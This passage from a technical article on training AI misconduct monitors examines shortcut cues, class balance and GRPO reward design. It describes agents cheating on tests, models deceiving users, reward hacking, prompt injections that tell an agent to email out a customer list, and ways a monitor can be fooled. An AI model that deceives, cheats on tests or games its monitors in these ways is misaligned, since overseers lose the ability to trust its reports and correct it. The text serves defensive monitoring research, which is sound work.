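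Abbasi and colleagues saw the same contrast with agents. Holding out some *AgentDrift* tasks made no measurable difference to their detectors, because all the tasks in a domain used the same tools. But when they trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, every AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. The same types of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo, so the task could be learned. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that prompts a general-purpose language model and was trained on neither dataset, reached 0.93. That score may be optimistic, since its developers had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo.

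The test should hold out whichever source might carry the cue, such as the generating model, the prompt template or the set of tools. But performance can also drop for other reasons. One of the detectors did badly on unfamiliar tools partly because it represented them all with a single "unknown" input that never appeared in training. Randomly hiding tool names during training recovered much of the lost performance.

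### Correct for changed class proportions

Holding out a source often changes the share of positives, which moves F1 even if the detector is just as good as before. In Verma's subject split, the share of fake articles in the test set fell from 46.1% to 11.9%. F1 combines recall with precision, and precision depends on this share:

precision = πH ÷ [πH + (1 − π)FA]

Here π is the share of positives, and H and FA are the flag rates for positives and negatives. The test set held about 1,312 fake articles and 9,712 genuine ones. The best linear classifier flagged 95% of the fake articles (about 1,246) and 5.5% of the genuine ones (about 531), so its precision was 70%.

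The correction keeps all the fake articles and randomly samples genuine ones to restore the original proportions. This leaves about 1,534 genuine articles, with 84 false alarms among them, and raises precision to 94%. Verma repeated the sampling 20 times and got an average F1 of 0.943. Nearly 14 points of the 18-point fall in F1 therefore came from the changed proportions, and about 5 came from worse performance. The false alarm rate had risen almost tenfold, from 0.6%.

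Verma measures lost ability mainly by average precision, which averages precision over all thresholds as recall rises. It fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475, or 5.2 points. Average precision depends on class proportions, though Verma treats it as unaffected by them. Abbasi and colleagues point out that such figures are not directly comparable between test sets with different proportions, so some of the 5.2-point drop may come from the smaller share of fake articles. AUROC, which does not depend on class proportions, fell by only 1.2 points.

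The formula also helps predict how a monitor will do in deployment, where misconduct is rare. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, yet if 2% of transcripts were attacks, only 7.6% of its flags would be correct. That figure varied from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of the negatives were difficult, so correcting only for the share of positives is not enough if the mix of negatives also changes.

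### Did more capacity make the shortcut worse?

Verma also trained DistilBERT, a pretrained language model with about 66 million parameters, on the same articles and splits. It had a higher F1 than the linear classifier on the random split (0.9993 against 0.9905), but its average precision fell more on new subjects (12.9 points against 5.2). Verma concludes that models with more capacity exploit the shortcut more efficiently.

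The direction of the result looks solid. Both models were tested on the same data, so the changed proportions don't explain the difference between them. DistilBERT's AUROC also fell further, by 3.5 points compared with 1.2 for the linear classifier. In each of five training runs, DistilBERT's average precision on new subjects was lower than the linear classifier's.

Capacity is a less certain explanation because the models differ in much more than size. DistilBERT has a different architecture and was pretrained on a large amount of text. Its input also included punctuation and digits, which the linear classifier's did not. Verma argues that this could only help DistilBERT, but punctuation is part of a publisher's style and could have strengthened the shortcut. DistilBERT's input was limited to the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each article. Verma tested a longer limit on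 the random split but not on the new subjects.

The linear classifiers are a reason for doubt. Logistic regression used the same features as the best linear classifier, and so had the same number of weights, but lost 9.7 points of average precision. Changing the training method alone therefore made a difference of 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.7-point gap between DistilBERT and the best linear classifier. DistilBERT's best run also scored higher on new subjects than logistic regression.

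The experiment does show that a more capable model can score well on ordinary validation and still fail badly on new subjects. DistilBERT scored 0.9995 on validation articles from the training subjects but 0.26 on articles from new subjects, where it labelled about 77% of genuine articles as fake. Much of the drop came from a poorly placed threshold, since the best possible threshold would have given 0.80.

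### Why labels alone may not decide which rule a model learns

Verma's explanation for the shortcut does not depend on the comparison with DistilBERT. Suppose that `sync_bridge` appeared in all 1,000 positives and in none of the negatives. A monitor could flag every transcript that contains the tool name, or every transcript in which the recipient had no right to the records. Both rules give the correct verdict on all 2,000 transcripts, so any training objective that depends only on the verdict and the label, including a verdict-only reward, must give them the same score.

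This is an identifiability problem, meaning the data cannot determine which of two explanations is right. Adding parameters or more transcripts of the same kind doesn't solve it. The monitor will tend to learn whichever rule is easier, usually the one based on the tool name. The news corpus has the same problem because no publisher appears in both classes.

Size could still matter here, since the easiest rule to learn may differ between a small and a large model. But if the small monitor learned to rely on the tool name and the large one learned to check recipients, that would not show that the small one was incapable of checking them, because its training never required it to.

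The argument strictly holds only when the cue and the label always agree. In the original version of the example, the 200 exceptions make the objective favour checking the recipient, though a large model might memorise them instead. Training answers that explain the verdict can also make the objective distinguish checking the recipient from relying on the cue, because they contain information that the labels lack. The most direct fix is to add matched pairs in which the tool name appears with both labels.

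### Instructed and natural misconduct

Natural misconduct is rare, so developers often create positive examples by instructing a model to misbehave. If only the positive examples come from such instructions, the instruction and any change in style it causes are cues that always agree with the label.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, measured how this affects detectors called probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations instead of its text. The model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, deceived users either because it was instructed to or because the scenario gave it an incentive. The table shows the probes' accuracy averaged over honest and deceptive responses.

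| Deception in the probe's training data | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 100% | 89.3% |
| Spontaneous | 98.0% | 93.4% |

Probes trained on spontaneous examples transferred almost completely, but those trained on instructed ones did not. The gap was far wider when the probes also had to name the type of deception. Those trained on instructed examples recognised 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications, while those trained on spontaneous examples recognised 92.5%. In the instructed data, the label came from the instruction, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting that the model had been told to lie. The results come from one model, and an AI judge labelled the spontaneous cases.

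*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a larger gap. Its detector separated instructed deception from truthful answers almost perfectly, but at its working threshold it flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from a 70-billion-parameter model. The missed lies were subtle, according to the paper, so natural examples may be harder to detect than instructed ones, as well as different in style.

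Instructed positives don't always cause this problem. Jiang and colleagues trained their detectors on transcripts from a coding agent told to pass the tests "by any means necessary". When they removed that phrase from the prompt, the agent still cheated in 19.5% of its attempts. Without retraining, the detectors caught 76% to 96% of the cheating and flagged at most 3% of the honest attempts. This is probably because the honest and cheating attempts used in training came from the same prompt and were labeled by what the agent did, so the instruction could not reveal the label. Cheating on tests also leaves plain evidence in the files, which deception may not.

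Varying the style of the examples may also help. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), adding versions in four writing styles to the training data produced probes that worked on styles absent from that data. A developer who has only a few natural positives can keep them all for testing, though the result will be imprecise. MALT has 103 natural examples of agents cheating on their tasks, and if a monitor caught 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points.

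## Building matched examples and balancing the classes

Deleting a cue found by an audit may leave other traces of the same difference in the transcripts. Adding matched pairs is a more reliable repair. Each pair has a positive and a negative transcript that share task, context and style and differ only in the conduct. In the customer-records example, one transcript could show an agent using `sync_bridge` to send records to an outsider. The other would have the same task, earlier steps and tool, but the agent would send the records to an authorised colleague.

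Cue strength, the share of training examples in which the cue agrees with the label, starts at 90% in the example. Suppose the developer makes a matched negative for each of the 1,000 positives. The result depends on what the developer does with the old data.

| Training set | Positives with `sync_bridge` | Negatives with `sync_bridge` | Cue strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 90% |
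| Matched negatives added to the old ones | 900 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 63% |
| Matched negatives in place of the old ones | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 50% |

If the developer keeps the old negatives, the tool's presence still helps predict the label, because 47% of the transcripts that contain the tool are positives, compared with 9% of those that don't. Replacing the old negatives removes this correlation. Making a partner for every transcript, positive or negative, also removes the correlation and lets the developer keep all the old data.

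### Generating safe and unsafe versions of the same transcript

Zheng and colleagues automated much of this work for StepGuard, their four-billion-parameter monitor. Their generator first chooses a source of risk, a way for the agent to fail, a type of harm and 8 to 15 tools. A language model, GLM-5.1, drafts a scenario from these and turns it into a plan that should mark exactly one step as the first unsafe action. If a plan marks no such step or several, the program has the model write a new one.

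GLM-5.1 then produces the unsafe transcript by acting out the plan, writing both the agent's steps and most of the tools' replies. If the risk is a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output, GLM-5.1 puts the instruction where the agent will see it when choosing the risky action.

To make the safe versions, the generator keeps everything before the risky step and rewrites the rest twice. In the "refuse" version, the agent declines in one sentence, and the transcript usually ends there. In the "aware" version, it briefly explains the risk and continues the task safely. Suppose the agent is summarising a web page that contains an instruction to email out a customer list. The unsafe agent sends the list, while the aware one points out the instruction, ignores it and finishes the summary.

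The generator also writes a separate benign transcript that uses the same tools for a task with no attack. For 15 especially sensitive tools, including payment services, it also pairs each unsafe call with an authorised call to the same tool.

Many of the results are unusable. In one batch of 5,250 groups, 96% passed an automatic check of format and tool inputs, but only 1,630 (31%) also passed a quality review by GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1 also wrote and labelled the transcripts, so it could miss its own mistakes at every stage.

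Each group contains three safe transcripts and one unsafe one, and the final pool was 73% safe. Zheng and colleagues sampled from this pool to get 3,500 safe and 3,500 unsafe training examples. A sample with equal classes cannot keep every group whole, so it may include some transcripts without their matches. A developer could preserve matched pairs by taking one safe version from the same group as each unsafe transcript.

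### What the ablations tested

An ablation removes one component of a method to measure its contribution. Zheng and colleagues ran two ablations on their training data, using only SFT and equal numbers of examples. In one, benign transcripts with reused tools produced the six-point rise in F1 on TS-Bench-Harm, a test in which the monitor judges single actions.

The other ablation tested prefix supervision, or training on transcripts cut off partway, with a label for the latest action. Prefix supervision raised average accuracy on three tests of whole transcripts from 80.4% to 83.8%. F1 rose less, from 82.0 to 83.4, which suggests that much of the gain came from fewer false alarms.

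Neither ablation compared matched transcripts with unmatched ones, so the contribution of the shared earlier steps is unknown. The project also reran its tests without retraining the models, so it is unclear how much the figures would vary between training runs.

Removing 186 training examples whose tools closely resembled those in the tests did not lower the monitor's average accuracy, which went from 79.2% to 80.9%. This makes it less likely that the monitor did well because it had seen similar tools before.

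The tool cue probably still has some effect on the finished monitor. Zheng and colleagues read all 307 of its false alarms and attributed 134 of them (44%) to benign uses of sensitive tools. In another 79, the transcript contained something suspicious that the agent had handled safely. These counts suggest measuring the cue's effect on benign uses of sensitive tools, but they don't give its size because they leave out the benign uses that the monitor judged correctly.

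### What matching leaves behind

Matching the earlier steps doesn't control for the style of the steps that follow. GLM-5.1 wrote the refuse and aware versions under special instructions to recognise the risk, so the safe versions contain a sentence about the danger and the refusals end early. A monitor could learn to label a transcript safe whenever the agent comments on a risk. It would then miss an agent that writes a warning and does the harmful thing anyway.

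The separate benign transcripts reduce this problem because they are safe without any such comment. But they don't share their earlier steps with an unsafe transcript, so within the matched versions the comment still predicts the safe label. To test for this, an auditor can train a word-count classifier only on the agent's comments after the branching point. If it predicts the label well, the developer could remove the comments from every version, or add unsafe versions in which the agent mentions the risk and goes ahead. METR followed the same principle by editing its positives and negatives in the same way.

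The finished monitor correctly classified 82 of 100 human-checked transcripts from an unrelated Nvidia dataset, so it did not depend entirely on GLM-5.1's style. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 8 points.

Another method avoids telling the agent to behave safely. *ExpGuard* (2026) deals with agents that reuse records of past tasks, which an attacker may have corrupted. It restores the agent's environment to the moment before the agent would use a record, then runs the task once with the original record and once with a neutralised version. The example is positive if the attack succeeds only with the original. The agent chooses its own actions in both runs, so neither contains a scripted refusal. A monitor could still use the neutralised record as a cue, and the method yields positives only if the attack sometimes succeeds. *ExpGuard* also keeps all versions of a record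 together in either the training data or the test data, which is necessary for any set of matched pairs.

Some negatives need no rewriting, because agents often see an attack and don't obey it. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) shows why these cases should be in the training data. Probes read the internal activations of a Qwen2.5-7B agent before it acted and predicted whether it would obey a planted instruction. Of the 280 runs, the agent obeyed in 141, saw the instruction but did not obey in 99, and faced no attack in 40.

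When the negatives included both resisted attacks and clean runs, a probe learned mainly to detect attacks. It separated resisted attacks from clean runs with an AUROC of 1.000, but obeyed from resisted attacks with an AUROC of 0.672. Training on attacked runs alone raised the second figure to 0.763 for the same type of probe and 0.853 for a stronger one. A word-count classifier trained on the same runs scored 0.855, about the same as the stronger probe, so most of the improvement came from the choice of negatives rather than access to the model's internals. These last two scores fell to about 0.8 when Sinha kept each user task on one side of the train/test split. Two other models gave different results with the mixed negatives, so a developer has to repeat this check for each model.

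### When all the sampled verdicts agree

After building the matched examples, the developer has to decide how many of each class to use. Counting transcripts is not enough under GRPO, because the model learns nothing from a group of verdicts that are all right or all wrong.

Let p be the chance that one sampled verdict on a given transcript is right. If the samples are independent, all eight are right with probability p⁸ and all eight are wrong with probability (1 − p)⁸. The chance of a mixed group, which does produce learning, is therefore

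1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Chance that one verdict is right | Chance of a mixed group of eight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) proves that for any group size of three or more, there is an accuracy below which most groups produce no learning. For groups of eight, this threshold is about 8%. By symmetry, most groups of eight also produce no learning when accuracy is above about 92%.

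Mixed groups also differ in how much they change the model. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the size of the update is proportional to √(k(8 − k)) ÷ 8, where k is the number of correct verdicts out of eight. This factor is 0.33 for one correct verdict and 0.5 for four. The average update across all groups, including those that produce no update, is about four times as large for a model that is right half the time as for one that is right 5% of the time.

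The formula overestimates the share of mixed groups if p is an average over many transcripts, because a model may always get some transcripts right and always get others wrong. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to classify contracts, peer reviews and hospital discharge summaries. Before reinforcement learning began, they sampled eight answers per document, and only 19% to 29% of these groups were mixed. For the peer reviews, their counts imply that between 72% and 89% of the answers were right. If every review had been equally difficult, at least 60% of the groups would have been mixed, but only 22% were. Counting mixed groups during training is therefore better than estimating their number from average accuracy.

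Rare classes make the shortage worse. If 5% of transcripts are positives, a batch of 64 contains about three. If the monitor flags each of them correctly 5% of the time, on average one of them produces any learning.

### How a low start can look like a lack of capacity

Suppose that, before training, a small monitor is right on 5% of positives without `sync_bridge` and a large one on 50%. Given the same training, the small monitor has far fewer correct answers of its own to learn from. If it still misses these cases afterward, it may wrongly appear to lack the capacity to detect them.

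Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, produced a gap like this on grade-school mathematics without changing the one-billion-parameter model. With three worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 18.3% of questions correctly, and 80 steps of GRPO raised this to 44.4%. With only the question in the prompt, it started at 0.23%, and two training runs of the same length ended at 8.9% and 1.3%. Hou scored these two runs on the model's most likely answers instead of random samples. Someone who saw only those two runs might have concluded that a model of this size could not learn the task.

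Part of the final gap comes from the worked examples, which also help the model after training. The model started low mostly because, given only the question, it tended to continue the text instead of answering. A small monitor may also struggle with the required format, so it is worth checking whether its early errors are wrong verdicts or unreadable answers. A short SFT stage can fix the unreadable answers.

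Changing the training algorithm can also make a large difference. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) compared several ways of calculating the advantage, with the model and group size fixed. A variant of GRPO that learns nothing from unanimous groups raised accuracy by only 2.9 points over the untrained model. Giving every right answer +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the rest of the group, raised it by 48.3 points, to 73.8%. Larger groups also recovered much of the lost learning. By the formula, sampling 32 verdicts instead of eight would raise the share of mixed groups at 5% accuracy from 34% to 81%, but would require four times as many samples.

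A shortage of mixed groups doesn't explain every failure, though. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 156 hard questions through five training runs and found that each had at least one mixed group in at least one run. Of these questions, 35 improved slowly despite having at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable question. If a small monitor gets plenty of mixed groups on some type of misconduct and doesn't improve, limited capacity becomes a more plausible explanation, though noisy labels or a poor learning rate could have the same effect.

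### Reweighting and resampling the classes

Training a monitor on equal numbers of positives and negatives doesn't guarantee that it will be equally accurate on both. Zheng and colleagues used balanced data for supervised fine-tuning, and their monitor still flagged too much. To correct this, they use Balance-GRPO, which multiplies each advantage by two weights. The first is larger for the class that is rarer in the batch. The second is larger for the class the monitor currently judges less accurately, and rises by about 20% for a 10-point shortfall in accuracy.

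They compared it with ordinary GRPO and two simpler remedies. One made 70% of the examples negatives, and the other gave negatives a fixed weight of 1.5 and positives 0.5. The last two columns of the table are approximate values derived from the published accuracies.

| Training | Negatives right | Positives right | Gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 69.3% | 91.1% | 21.8 | 1.85 | −0.42 |
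| Ordinary GRPO | 75.3% | 88.3% | 13.0 | 1.87 | −0.25 |
| Balance-GRPO | 78.4% | 86.4% | 8.0 | 1.88 | −0.16 |
| GRPO, fixed weights | 85.4% | 77.5% | 7.9 | 1.81 | 0.15 |
| 70% negatives | 84.5% | 76.2% | 8.3 | 1.73 | 0.15 |

Balance-GRPO reduced the gap between the classes from 13.0 to 8.0 points, but d′ hardly changed. On these tests, it mostly made the monitor flag less readily and did little to help it distinguish misconduct from benign conduct. This was still useful in AgentDojo, where the monitor had to approve an agent's actions. The share of benign tasks completed rose from 85.3% with ordinary GRPO to 90.7%, while successful attacks rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%. On the 100 human-checked transcripts, Balance-GRPO improved accuracy on both classes, which would mean better detection, but the gain was seven transcripts.

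Reweighting cannot help with unanimous groups, because their advantages are zero and stay zero under any weight. The method developed by Zhou and colleagues instead draws more candidates than it needs for each class, samples eight answers to each, and discards the unanimous groups. It then fills the class's quota from the remaining candidates, adding random examples if there are too few.

Doing this separately for each class made a large difference on one dataset, where the task was to predict whether a patient would return to hospital. In the data, 22% of patients returned, but when the method discarded unanimous groups without regard to class, the model predicted a return for only 6%. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, was 0.586, compared with 0.652 when class quotas were used. On the peer reviews and contracts, quotas changed macro-F1 by less than 0.01, even though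 the rarest of the three contract classes made up only 11% of the data.

### Evidence for keeping the natural proportions

A balanced training set can also lead to more false alarms than one with natural proportions. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) used SFT to adapt an eight-billion-parameter safety classifier to prompts from users in Taiwan. One version trained on 16,267 prompts, of which 7.2% were unsafe, close to the rate in real conversations. The other trained on 2,336 prompts, half of them unsafe.

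| Training data | Unsafe prompts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2% unsafe | 125 of 133 | 1 of 532 |
| 50% unsafe | 128 of 133 | 5 of 532 |

The false alarm rates are imprecise because they are based on so few errors, but the difference between them could matter when misconduct is rare. If 2% of prompts were unsafe, about 91% of the first model's flags would be correct, compared with 68% of the second's.

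The training sets differed in size as well as proportions. Both contained about 1,170 unsafe prompts, but the natural one had about 15,100 safe prompts and the balanced one about 1,170. The wider range of safe examples could account for the lower false alarm rate. The result also comes from SFT on single prompts, where unanimous groups do not arise, so it may not apply to GRPO on agent transcripts.

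Zheng and colleagues found a similar effect under GRPO. Ordinary GRPO reached 79.6% accuracy when 75% of the examples in the training batches were positive, and 84.0% when 25% were. Weighting by class count reduced this difference from 4.4 points to 1.9. Two model sizes could easily differ by 4.4 points, so both need to be trained with the same proportion of positive examples.

Much more extreme proportions can cause other problems, at least without labels. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to detect malicious computer commands using methods that had no labels for the task. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75.

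### Why balancing the classes does not remove a cue

The classes in the original `sync_bridge` data were already balanced, yet the tool name predicted the label 90% of the time. Class weights don't change this, because they apply equally to positives with and without the tool.

GRPO can even strengthen the cue. Suppose a monitor is initially right on 50% of its attempts at positives with the tool and 5% of its attempts at those without it. If all transcripts of the same type are equally difficult, one pass through the data produces about 893 mixed groups from the 900 positives with the tool and 34 from the 100 without it. The tool appears in 90% of the positives but in 96% of those the monitor learns from. A matched set with 500 positives of each type would still produce about 496 mixed groups with the tool and 168 without it.

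Matched negatives counteract this because the monitor loses reward when it flags a legitimate use of `sync_bridge`. This works only if the matched negatives' own groups are mixed, so a developer should count mixed groups separately for each combination of label and cue. If one combination has too few, the sampling method of Zhou and colleagues could set a quota for each of the four combinations instead of each class.

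A model may also rely on a cue before any monitor training. Canavan and colleagues took mathematics problems with one right and one wrong solution, picked one of the two at random and added a note that a character agreed with it. The note was uncorrelated with correctness, but it lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. These methods had no labels for the task. Training on labelled matched pairs should reduce such reliance, but the tester has to measure the cue's effect afterwards to find out by how much.

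### What to keep the same across model sizes

A fair comparison of model sizes uses the same transcripts, matched pairs, class proportions and cue strength for every model. It also uses the same prompt, group size and number of training steps.

Methods that adapt to the model make it harder to separate the effect of model size from that of training data. Balance-GRPO calculates its weights from each monitor's errors, and dynamic sampling keeps only the transcripts that the monitor sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. A small and a large monitor trained under the same rule could therefore learn from different transcripts with different weights. This is acceptable if the aim is to compare the best monitor obtainable at each size. If the aim is to isolate the effect of size, the main comparison should use a fixed list of transcripts and fixed weights, with the adaptive method as a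 separate condition.

The number of mixed groups will still differ between model sizes because it depends on starting accuracy. The experimenter can record this number for each model size and each combination of label and cue, then repeat the small model's training with larger groups or more SFT beforehand. If the small model's cue effect falls towards the large model's, part of the original gap came from the small model having fewer mixed groups to learn from.

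## Checking whether the reward pays for the shortcut

A cue may still predict the label after a developer adds matched pairs. The reward determines how much a monitor gains by following the cue, and the developer can calculate that gain before training.

### What the cue and the evidence each earn

Suppose a cue matches the label in 95% of both positive and negative training transcripts, and a small monitor that ignored the cue and read the evidence would get 85% of its verdicts right. If the reward depends only on the verdict, with 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, following the cue earns an average of 0.95 per transcript and reading the evidence earns 0.85, so training will tend to strengthen the shortcut.

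The developer could instead give half the reward for the right verdict and the other half only if the monitor also names the right type of misconduct, much as Zheng and colleagues did for StepGuard. Suppose that a monitor following the cue guesses the type correctly for 25% of the positives it flags, while one reading the evidence names it correctly for 80%. On positives, their average rewards are:

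cue: 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) ≈ 0.59

evidence: 0.85 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.77

Suppose a larger model gets 97% of verdicts right from the evidence and names the type as accurately as the small one does.

| Model and reward | Following the cue | Reading the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small, verdict-only | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Small, verdict and type | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Large, verdict-only | 0.95 | 0.97 |
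| Large, verdict and type | 0.59 | 0.87 |

Relying on the cue earns more reward than relying on the evidence only for the small model with the verdict-only reward. Comparing the two sizes under that reward would therefore point to size as the cause, while comparing the two rewards on the small model would point to the reward. Changing either one removes the incentive to use the cue, so the shortcut may have no single cause. The data also matter, because if matched pairs reduced cue strength to 50%, relying on the evidence would earn more reward in all four rows.

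The two-part reward is less effective once benign transcripts are included. A benign transcript has no type of misconduct to identify, so a correct "benign" verdict would normally earn the full reward. With equal numbers of benign and misconduct transcripts, the small model's average reward is 0.77 for using the cue and 0.81 for using the evidence. If fewer than about 37% of the transcripts contain misconduct, using the cue earns more again.

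These rewards are only a guide to what a monitor will learn. GRPO reinforces answers that the model already samples, so a monitor that never uses the evidence gets no reward for using it. A monitor can also use the evidence when it is clear and the cue when it isn't. The large model could therefore still show some cue effect.

Reinforcement learning can make a model rely heavily on a cue. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) trained models to rate image quality and added text cues to the prompt, such as a numerical hint, that agreed with the human ratings during training. With the hints intact, the rank correlation between the model's ratings and the human ratings was 0.88 (1 would be perfect agreement). It fell to about zero when the researchers reversed the hints. Control models trained with uninformative cues stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 throughout.

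### Reward changes that GRPO cancels out

If the verdict is yes or no and the reward depends only on the verdict, the label and the cue, the reward can take only two values within a GRPO group. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the advantages are the same whatever the two values are, as long as the right verdict gets the higher reward. Replacing 1 and 0 with +1 and −1, or doubling the reward on every positive, therefore doesn't change the advantages.

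This matters for a repair in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), which changes the reward only when the cue is wrong. It then adds a bonus for a right answer and a penalty for following the cue. With a cue strength of 95% and the small model above, the bonus and penalty would each have to be about 1.2 times the reward for a right verdict before using the evidence gave a higher average score. But for a yes-or-no monitor under ordinary GRPO, even a much larger penalty would leave the advantages unchanged. The method can do more when there are several possible answers, because some wrong answers follow the cue and others don't.

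A developer who wants such weights to affect training can apply them to the advantages after the division, as Balance-GRPO does, or leave the division out. The two-part reward avoids the problem on positives because it can give different scores to answers with the same verdict.

### Four rewards for finding flaws in code

Detecting security flaws in software is similar to monitoring because the model reads a long text, decides whether something in it is wrong, and can give the right verdict for a bad reason. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 15,594 examples of C and C++ code and tested it on 1,970 more. The examples came in pairs: a function with a known flaw and the same function after the fix. They removed code comments to reduce leakage and split the data by date.

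They first used SFT to teach the model from a larger model's answers, then ran GRPO with four different rewards:

| Reward | How the model earns it |
|---|---|
| Label | +1 for the right label, −1 otherwise |
| Type | +1 for the right type of flaw, or its direct parent or child in a standard catalogue, −1 otherwise |
| Root cause | +1 if a judge model finds that the analysis matches the known flaw, −1 otherwise |
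| Rubric | 40% for the type, 20% for the location and 40% for the explanation, using a separate rubric for each example |

The label reward left the model worse than it was after SFT. Li and colleagues attribute this to lucky guesses, which earned the same reward as sound analysis. With the type reward, the model came to call nearly all code safe. They call both results reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its reward without doing the intended task. The root-cause and rubric rewards both improved the model.

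The expected rewards can explain the collapse under the type reward. In a sample of the untrained model's answers, it correctly labelled 138 flawed functions as vulnerable but gave the right type for only 16 of them (12%). SFT presumably raised that share. At 12%, though, flagging flawed code would earn an average of −0.76, only slightly better than the −1 for missing it. If a false alarm earned −1 and a correct "safe" earned +1, flagging would score higher on average only when the model was more than about 89% sure the code was flawed. Rewarding the correct type is useful alongside a reward for the verdict, but on its own it can make answering "safe" the best policy.

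The main test counted a pair as correct only if the model found the real flaw in the original code and recognised that the fixed version no longer had it. The untrained model did this for 7.5% of pairs, and the SFT model for 15.0%. GRPO reached about 19% with the root-cause reward and 21.1% with the rubric. MARCO, another group's GRPO method that rewards the label, scored 11.5% when reproduced on the same base model, but its recipe may differ in more than the reward. All of these experiments used a four-billion-parameter model, so they don't show whether a larger one would have avoided the shortcut when trained with the label reward.

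### Which part of the reward helped?

*VULPO* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, suggests that rewarding explanations is only part of the solution. It also trained Qwen3-4B on paired code. Its reward scored whether the model identified the actual flaw, with additional scores for the location and the explanation. It also gave more weight to examples the model often got wrong, and to flawed code because calling code safe was easier for the model.

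In the table, the last three columns follow from the published scores, with equal numbers of flawed and fixed functions.

| Training | Accuracy | Flaws found | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.4% | 47% | 30% | 0.4 |
| GRPO, label and format only | 57.6% | 45% | 30% | 0.4 |
| VULPO without extra weight on flawed code | 60.7% | 50% | 29% | 0.6 |
| VULPO without location and explanation scores | 67.9% | 70% | 34% | 0.9 |
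| Full VULPO | 68.3% | 76% | 39% | 1.0 |

Training on the label again left the model below SFT, but by less than a point, which could easily be variation between runs. Removing the location and explanation scores from the full method lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, while removing the extra weight on flawed code lowered it by 7.6. The extra weight made the model flag more often, but it also raised d′. It could have this effect because *VULPO* leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

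The ablation removed the explanation scores but kept the most important part of the evidence-based reward. The model still had to identify the actual flaw to earn a reward for flagging flawed code. The small effect of removing the scores therefore doesn't mean that a verdict-only reward would have done nearly as well.

The judge model is a bigger problem. *VULPO* used GPT-4.1-mini both to assign rewards and to mark the test. Li and colleagues later checked 400 of GPT-4.1-mini's judgments by hand and found that it had accepted 59 wrong answers, most of which gave a plausible type of flaw but faulty reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B made one mistake on the same answers. With that stricter judge, the untrained model's F1 was 15.2, compared with 38.0 in *VULPO*. The test data were not identical, but training can't explain the gap, so *VULPO*'s scores are probably too high.

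Both papers also counted how often a correct label came with a correct explanation. Of the untrained Qwen3-4B's 138 correct flags, only about 15 identified the real cause. A later version of *VULPO* reported the same count for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and about 34% of its 5,527 correct flags identified the real cause. A label reward would therefore have rewarded a wrong explanation in about nine out of ten correct flags from the small model and about two out of three from the large one. This fits the idea that capacity and reward act together, but the two models also differ in training, and a wrong explanation doesn't prove that the model followed a cue.

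### Changing only the reward at two model sizes

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two rewards at two model sizes. The judges read two answers to a question, listed reasons and chose the better answer. One reward depended only on the choice. The other multiplied the reward for the choice by a score for how well the reasons matched those of human experts, so a wrong choice earned nothing and a right choice with poor reasons earned little. The rest of the training was the same.

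| Model | Average score, verdict-only | Average score, verdict × reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.3% | 84.6% |

After the reward was changed, the 14B judge scored higher than the 30B judge trained with the verdict-only reward. The change improved the 14B model by 6.1 points and the 30B model by 4.3, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The 30B model is also a mixture of experts that uses only about three billion parameters per word, fewer than the 14B model uses.

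During training, the reward for correct choices was nearly identical under the verdict-only and combined schemes, so tracking it alone would not have revealed how the reasons differed. Agreement with the human reasons started at 25%, then fell to 21% under the verdict-only reward and rose to 37% under the combined one. Under the verdict-only reward, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

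These measurements cover only what the judges wrote, and a model's written reasons may not be what determined its verdict. The better test scores suggest that the combined reward improved more than just the writing, but they don't measure reliance on a cue. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the written reasons, the judge made choices that contradicted them, so the verdict has to remain part of the reward.

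### Order bias in J1

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward against a specific cue, the order in which a judge sees two answers. It used GRPO to train judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers. Such judges often have an order bias, meaning that their verdict depends on which answer comes first, even though position has nothing to do with quality.

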